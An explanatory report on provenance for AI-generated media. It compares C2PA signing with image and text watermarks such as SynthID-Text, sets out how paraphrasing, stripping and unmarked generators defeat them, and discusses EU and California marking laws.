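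An attacker can discredit an authentic photograph without forging a watermark. In one of Microsoft's "reversal" attacks, someone uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to the photograph, then publishes it. The tool correctly adds its watermark. A detector that reads only the watermark then reports AI involvement, and viewers may dismiss everything in the photograph. As with the re-recorded fake that carries a valid camera signature, a genuine system has attached a true but misleading statement.

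Microsoft proposes showing more detail. If the tool also signed a manifest, a validator could display the original photograph and outline the changed area, so a reader could see that the AI had only touched up a patch of sky. But a forger can strip the manifest and leave the watermark, and the reader then learns only that AI was involved. Microsoft notes that people already use AI detector results to dismiss authentic material.

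Developers of photo-editing tools have to decide how small an edit to mark. Marking every edit puts an AI signal on millions of ordinary family photographs, but ignoring small ones leaves some important changes unmarked. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says some edits may be too small to label and detect, and gives the example of recolouring a small flower in the background. That edit is harmless, but a wallet or a weapon can take up as few pixels as a flower. Gowal and colleagues say they still have to work on marks that cover only part of a picture or recording.

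### Generators that leave out the mark

The simplest way to avoid a watermark is to use a generator that doesn't add one. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run the model on their own computer and control the entry point.

Nemecek and colleagues switched off a built-in watermark for a legitimate reason. They generated their images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model whose standard software adds its own watermark, and they wanted only their own mark in the images. This required no security breach because they were free to change the software.

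Gowal and colleagues say that protecting watermarks in open models needs more work, since an attacker can study the whole model. A developer could train a model to watermark its outputs without a separate marking step, but a user might be able to remove the watermark by training the model further, and older models without watermarks will remain available.

Many ordinary services also omit watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The share of AI pictures with a watermark could be much higher if most people use the largest services. But smaller services matter more for deception, because a forger can quickly switch to a generator without adequate watermarking, much as coltan exporters suspended by ITSCI could move to another tracing scheme.

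Suppose that 90% of AI pictures carry a detectable mark and no real photograph does. A clean scan would then cut the odds that a picture is synthetic by a factor of ten. But if forgers mostly chose unmarked generators, so that only 20% of deceptive fakes carried a mark, a clean scan would cut the odds that a picture is a deceptive fake by only a fifth. A platform could use the 90% figure to estimate how much synthetic material it hosts, but an election office checking a suspicious video needs the figure for deceptive fakes.

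### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues gave the same 500 watermarked images two manifests to produce files whose manifest and watermark contradict each other. One manifest listed an AI model as the image's source. The other recorded only an edit in a photo program and left out the field that identifies AI-generated content. The C2PA standard doesn't require signers to fill in that field, so both manifests were valid.

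They then uploaded one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker. With the honest manifest, the checker reported an AI-generated picture. With the other manifest, it described the image as a picture that somebody had edited and did not mention AI. The watermark was intact both times, but the checker didn't test for it. The checker warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A certificate from the trust list would have prevented the warning.

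The omission could also be unintentional. Someone might save an AI-generated picture without its manifest, brighten it months later in a program that signs its output, and publish the result. The program would accurately record the brightening, but it would have no basis for recording the use of AI unless its developers had built it to look for a watermark.

To catch the contradiction, Nemecek and colleagues wrote a simple rule that flags any image with a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI and a watermark that indicates it. The rule sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, but under favourable conditions. The same team had added the watermarks and knew exactly what to look for, and Pixel Seal is one of the most robust watermarks available. With a weaker one, routine handling could remove the watermark and leave only the misleading manifest, which the rule would not flag. The experiment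 shows that combining the checks is technically easy. The harder part is organisational, since different groups built the two systems and neither system requires checking the other.

A flag also doesn't show which signal is wrong. The picture might be an AI image with a misleading manifest, or a real photograph with an AI mark that somebody added to discredit it. An editor would have to investigate, perhaps by comparing the picture with the original file.

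Microsoft examined the combinations more systematically and included fingerprints. It allowed three possible results for the manifest, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, of which Microsoft counted 60 that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 of the 60 justified high confidence about where a file came from, and all 20 came down to two situations:

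- The file has a valid manifest whose hash matches it.
- The file has lost its manifest, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

Both situations depend on an exact hash. The watermark is used to find the manifest and never produces a high-confidence result on its own. The second situation is rarer than it looks because platforms usually change the bytes of the files they strip. Microsoft would therefore count most records recovered from social media as low confidence, even when the picture looks the same.

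Microsoft recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic specialists. Google's public detector instead reports the watermark by itself. Google's approach helps readers who see an AI picture stripped of its provenance metadata and would otherwise learn nothing about its origin, while Microsoft's better protects a photographer whose real picture somebody has run through an AI tool. A detector could serve both groups by reporting that AI made or altered the file and that the watermark can't show how much of it.

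### The European Union's marking duty

The EU's AI Act makes marking, previously voluntary, a legal duty for companies that provide generative AI. They must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty applies as far as is technically feasible and takes account of the limits of each kind of content. According to Microsoft's January 2026 summary, the duty takes effect in August 2026, and companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the summary was published, officials were still developing a code of practice on how to comply.

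Companies have since changed their products because of the Act. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU, saying it did so to comply. According to Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, text needs a different kind of mark, based on small changes in word choice, and Anthropic also plans to use one in its future models.

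Given Zhang and colleagues' result, a law requiring a mark that nobody could ever remove would probably be impossible to satisfy. California's AI Transparency Act comes close to this by requiring disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", so it matters that the requirement applies only to the extent technically feasible. Microsoft objects that such permanence is not technically feasible. A regulator could instead publish a list of ordinary changes that a mark must survive and a maximum false alarm rate, both of which a laboratory could test.

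Neither law covers everyone who can generate a picture. A developer can comply by releasing a model with its mark switched on, and a user can then switch it off at home. From January 2027, California will also bar platforms that host AI systems for others to download or use from knowingly offering one that leaves out the required disclosures. That should make unmarked models harder to find, at least on large sites that try to comply. China's rules prohibit anyone from deleting, altering or concealing the labels on AI content.

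### Signing and watermarking against the same three failures

Signing and watermarking have to withstand the same failures, but each breaks differently.

| Failure | Signing real media | Watermarking AI output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest entry | A genuine device signs a false picture, and the viewer gets false reassurance | The operator leaves out the mark, and the fake looks like any other unmarked picture |
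| Re-recording | A camera that photographs a screen gives a fake a valid signature | The fake keeps its mark if the mark survives the second camera |
| Stripping | An ordinary upload can remove the record | Ordinary uploads rarely remove a good mark, but a determined attacker often can |

Watermarks clearly do better than signing when platforms handle files carelessly. SynthID and Pixel Seal survived nearly all the routine changes that destroy a hard binding. The comparison is closer against forgers, who need little skill to defeat either method. They can photograph a screen to defeat signing or choose another generator to defeat watermarking.

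A false camera signature makes a fake more convincing than it would be with no provenance system, but a missing watermark leaves viewers no worse off unless they have learned to treat unmarked pictures as real.

Watermarks could also help signing cameras with their worst problem, which is that someone can photograph a fake on a screen and have it signed as real. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that programs should look for an existing watermark before they sign a picture. A camera could do the same, and refuse to certify a scene as real if the picture contained an AI generator's mark. This would work even if the screen left no visible traces, but it would not stop fakes from unmarked generators or old photographs of real events. The check depends on the mark surviving when a second camera photographs it, so a camera maker would first need to measure how often it does.

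## Text: signing and watermarking writing

A camera maker can try to protect the path from the scene to the signature, but writing has no sensor. It enters a file through a keyboard or a paste command, and software can't easily distinguish a sentence someone composed from one they copied from another screen. Goedecke gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet, pastes its contents into a new file and saves it. The new file would carry a record of human origin, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

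People also share writing without its file, since they quote a paragraph in a message far more often than they forward a document. And writing has little room for a hidden mark. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, note that even a small image of 256 by 256 pixels has over 65,000 places to hide a signal, while GPT-4 could usually handle only about 8,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Readers are also more likely to notice a wrong letter than a slightly brighter pixel.

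### What C2PA supports

C2PA has extended its standard to text in stages. Rosenthol (2023), who works at Adobe, announced that version 1.4 covered e-books and could identify the passages that AI had written or edited. C2PA (2026) announced in February that version 2.3 had added plain text documents.

Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher helped write this part of the standard and sells services based on it. The table also covers office documents and PDFs, and its last two columns follow from where each kind of file keeps its manifest.

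| Kind of text | Where the manifest sits | Someone copies all the visible text | Someone copies one paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office document or PDF | Inside the file | Lost | Lost |
| Web page | In a part of the page that readers don't see | Lost | Lost |
| Source code and similar files | In a comment, often as a link | Survives if the comment is copied too | Lost, or no longer matches |
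| Plain text | In invisible characters after the last word | Survives if the software keeps those characters | Lost, or no longer matches |

The plain text method stores the manifest in invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally change the form of the character before them and display nothing themselves. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte of the manifest. Most selectors take up four bytes, so a 5-kilobyte manifest would add nearly 20 kilobytes to the text, about five times the size of a 600-word article.

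In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. They think the EU's marking requirement may have pushed C2PA to adopt it. They concede that the design is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. The manifest is probably at greater risk, because any program that removes stray invisible characters would delete it.

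Even when the manifest survives copying, the hard binding breaks if a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones. Publishers can keep the manifest in a repository instead, but a reader who has only a pasted paragraph still needs a way to find the manifest.

A manifest that survives can establish little about who wrote the text. C2PA attributes a statement in the manifest to the signer unless the manifest names another source, such as a person who typed it in. "A human wrote this" is therefore a declaration, like a farmer's claim that grain is organic, and no laboratory test can identify the text's author.

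### A pattern in the choice of words

A watermark can survive copying because it is in the wording. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking among the likely ones at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random number that would normally decide that choice with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether the word choices match it.

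*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) describes how the best-known early method, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, works.

1. Before each word, the program uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one. With a secret key, outsiders can't reproduce the split.
2. It raises the probability of every favoured word slightly, so the model picks those words more often.
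3. The detector rebuilds the list for each position and counts how many of the words in the text were favoured.

Suppose a text has *T* scored words, of which *g* are favoured, and that chance alone would make a share γ of them favoured. The detector computes

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words minus the number expected by chance. The bottom is how much the count of favoured words typically varies in unmarked text.

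With γ = 0.25, an unmarked 200-word text would contain about 50 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, *z* is about 6.5. Tamim and Khan used a threshold of 4, which only about one unmarked text in 30,000 should reach by chance. If someone rewrites the passage and leaves 60 favoured words, *z* falls to about 1.6, which roughly one unmarked text in twenty would reach.

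The formula also shows why short passages are hard to flag. In the example, 45% of the words are favoured. At that rate, *z* reaches 4 only after 75 words, so the method would miss most social media posts.

Padding also weakens the signal. If someone puts the 200 marked words inside 2,000 words of human writing, the detector should find about 590 favoured words, compared with 550 expected by chance, and *z* is only about 2. The detector could score each passage separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

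The test assumes that each word is a separate draw. If a song repeats its chorus ten times, a simple detector would count the same lucky words ten times, so a well-designed one scores repeated phrases only once.

### SynthID-Text and its live trial

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidates for the next word from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, rather than raising the probability of a list of words. In each round, the key determines whether each candidate scores 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. The default is 30 rounds with two candidates in each match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025).

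One round is enough to show why this need not distort the text. Suppose the model would write "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%. Two random draws are both "overcast" 64% of the time, both "grey" 4% of the time, and one of each 32% of the time. The key matters only when the draws differ:

- If the key favours "grey", that word appears 36% of the time.
- If the key favours "overcast", "grey" appears 4% of the time.
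- If the scores tie, a coin toss decides and "grey" appears 20% of the time.

The two words score the same in half of all contexts, and each scores higher in a quarter of them, so "grey" appears 20% of the time on average, as it would without a watermark. The detector averages the scores of all the words in a text. The average should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and somewhat higher for watermarked text.

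Where the model has only one sensible choice, both candidates are the same and no mark is possible. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…". Factual answers and computer code therefore carry weaker marks than essays.

Google tested whether users would notice a watermark by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary answers. It found no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The trial is good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users, but ratings don't measure whether it survives once the text leaves Gemini.

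Google first used SynthID-Text to mark answers in Gemini's website and app. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of the mark in the developer API, which matched Google's account. Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the mark applies in every product and country, though six older models may not carry it reliably if a customer changes the randomness settings.

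### Rewriting, translation and short passages

Outside researchers have mostly tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text because Google's checker gave a yes or no without a score, according to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025). Han and colleagues generated 200 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each, altered them in several ways, and compared them with 200 human-written passages. The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio, as for camera credentials earlier.

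| Change to the marked text | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged | A flag multiplies the odds of "marked" by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0% | probably over 60 |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% | 23 |
| Paraphrase, with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% | 4 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% | 3 |
| Pasted into ten times as much other text | 99.5% | 53% | 2 |

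The false alarms rose because Han and colleagues reset the detector's threshold for each test to get the best overall result. A detector in real use would have to keep one threshold, and would probably miss more altered texts instead. Translation through Japanese did the least damage, but the team suspects that the quality of the translation program matters more than the language.

Tamim and Khan used fixed thresholds and got much worse results. They tested the favoured-word method, a variant with one permanent list, and SynthID-Text on 30 unaltered watermarked texts each. The detectors missed 70%, 83% and 80% respectively. The SynthID-Text detector classed all 24 of the texts it missed as uncertain, which is a less serious error than declaring them unmarked. The researchers then had a small language model paraphrase the texts. The detectors missed 199 out of 200 paraphrases of texts they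 had originally caught.

That figure is less reliable than it looks because the 200 paraphrases came from only 20 original texts. The two studies' results on unaltered text may differ because Han and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results and used a model that continues web text, which probably leaves more of the word choice to chance than a chatbot giving polished answers. Both studies used open-source software, so neither tested Google's or Anthropic's own detector.

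Tamim and Khan asked whether a watermark could serve as evidence in a US federal court. The finding that matters most for that question is that SynthID-Text's detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) after a model that adds no watermark had paraphrased them. The researchers conclude that none of the three methods, as they set them up, meets the courts' standard.

A larger comparison, *Watermark under Fire*, tested ten watermarks against twelve kinds of alteration. According to Tamim and Khan, moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every watermark below 30%. The favoured-word method detected 86% of texts from one language model and 33% from another after the same alteration, so a detection rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another.

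Watermarks hold up better against many small edits, the attack used in the proof that no strong watermark is possible. *Sandcastles in the Storm* found that automated edits of this kind removed text watermarks only 26% of the time, partly because the software judging the quality of each edit was right only 77% of the time. This makes the proof a weaker guide to practice, but that matters little if one complete rewrite removes watermarks more often.

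Newer designs tie the mark to the meaning of the text as well as its words. In the harshest paraphrasing test, Han and colleagues' design, SynGuard, flagged 5% of unmarked texts, compared with 23% for SynthID-Text, and caught about as many marked ones. It took about twice as long to run. *DualGuard* (2025) reports a ranking score above 95 out of 100 even after GPT-4.1 had rephrased the text or translated it into Chinese and back. A design with a high ranking score can still miss many marked texts at a strict threshold, and both teams were testing their own designs.

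### When the mark is on the wrong text

A text watermark that survives editing can also help forgers. If a marked paragraph still passes detection after a few words change, someone can add a "not" to reverse its meaning, and the result would still look like the work of the AI company's model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites research by Pang and colleagues which concludes that robust text watermarks are inherently open to this kind of forgery. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) had already reported that researchers could copy marks as well as remove them. DualGuard is designed to detect and trace such forgeries.

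An honest user can produce a misleading watermark. When Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the argument belongs to the person who wrote the original. Light proofreading adds too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A university that treated a positive result as proof of cheating would therefore be hardest on students who write in one language and use Claude to translate into another.

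A mark can also reach text that the marked model never processed. Tamim and Khan note that if another developer trains a model on marked text, the new model can inherit traces of the pattern.

### Is an easily removed mark worth having?

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that rewording a text removes its watermark, because the signal consists of small choices between words. Even a weak unwatermarked model running on a home computer can reword a page. A public detector would make removal easier still, as it does for images. The EU's rules also call for watermarks to be interoperable, which Goedecke thinks would mean publishing methods that depend on secrecy.

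The evidence mostly supports Goedecke's argument about people who try to escape detection. Anthropic has partly avoided the problem of a public detector by limiting access to its detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

But many people don't try to evade detection. Someone who posts thousands of fake reviews on a shop's website may well paste them in unchanged, and so may a student working late at night. Goedecke accepts that most users won't be sophisticated enough to defeat a system of signed files. The same should hold for text watermarks, at least until common software offers a one-click way to evade them.

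In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke says that careful readers already recognise unedited AI prose and that detection software catches much of the rest, so a watermark exposes almost nobody new. This is probably right about who comes under suspicion, but it matters less for whether they are accused fairly. Detection software judges style, and people can write like a chatbot by accident. Goedecke concedes that they are far less likely to reproduce a watermark that way. A watermark detector with a strict threshold, run on a long, unaltered passage, should therefore accuse fewer innocent writers than software that judges style, although the 5.4% false alarm rate shows that this needs measuring for each detector.

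Watermarks may be most useful for measuring how common AI-generated text is. A review site could learn that a tenth of last month's reviews were watermarked, or that the share doubled after a competitor opened, without proving anything about any one reviewer. The true share of AI-generated reviews would be higher, because some models don't add watermarks and detectors can miss short or reworded reviews.

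### Signing as a publisher

All of these methods try to establish where words came from. Readers of a news report or public notice usually have more use for the name of someone who takes responsibility for it. A newspaper's signature on an article shows that the newspaper published those exact words. The newspaper has to correct them if they are wrong, whether a reporter typed them or an AI model drafted them.

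The original idea of C2PA was close to certified news. Microsoft researchers built an early prototype to certify news reports, videos and transcripts between a trusted source and the reader. According to the World Privacy Forum, a separate specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group now covers the identity of authors and organisations.

The EU's AI Act follows similar reasoning. A publisher that uses AI to write about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

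Signing an article gives its publisher a stronger incentive to be honest. Readers, rivals and the people in the story can all check it after publication, which raises the chance of being caught, and a newspaper that has to retract a fabrication loses some of the trust its business depends on. Signing therefore does most for outlets whose readers already know and value them, and a new site that signs everything gains little until it has built a reputation. A name doesn't guarantee that a statement is true, and suppliers of honey and ore who were well known in their trades still made false declarations.

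Identified publishing also copes better with copying. A reader who finds an alarming quotation in a group chat can search for the sentence on the newspaper's own site, which is much easier than tracing a cropped photograph. If the outlet keeps all its articles online, failing to find the sentence there is good evidence that somebody invented or altered it. This check catches false quotations and impersonated outlets even when the chat doesn't preserve a manifest.

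Some writers can't publish what they know under their own names. A newspaper can check a whistleblower's account, then publish and sign it, taking responsibility for the words while protecting the whistleblower's identity. A writer can also use a pseudonym and sign with the same key for years, so that readers can judge each new piece by the earlier ones.
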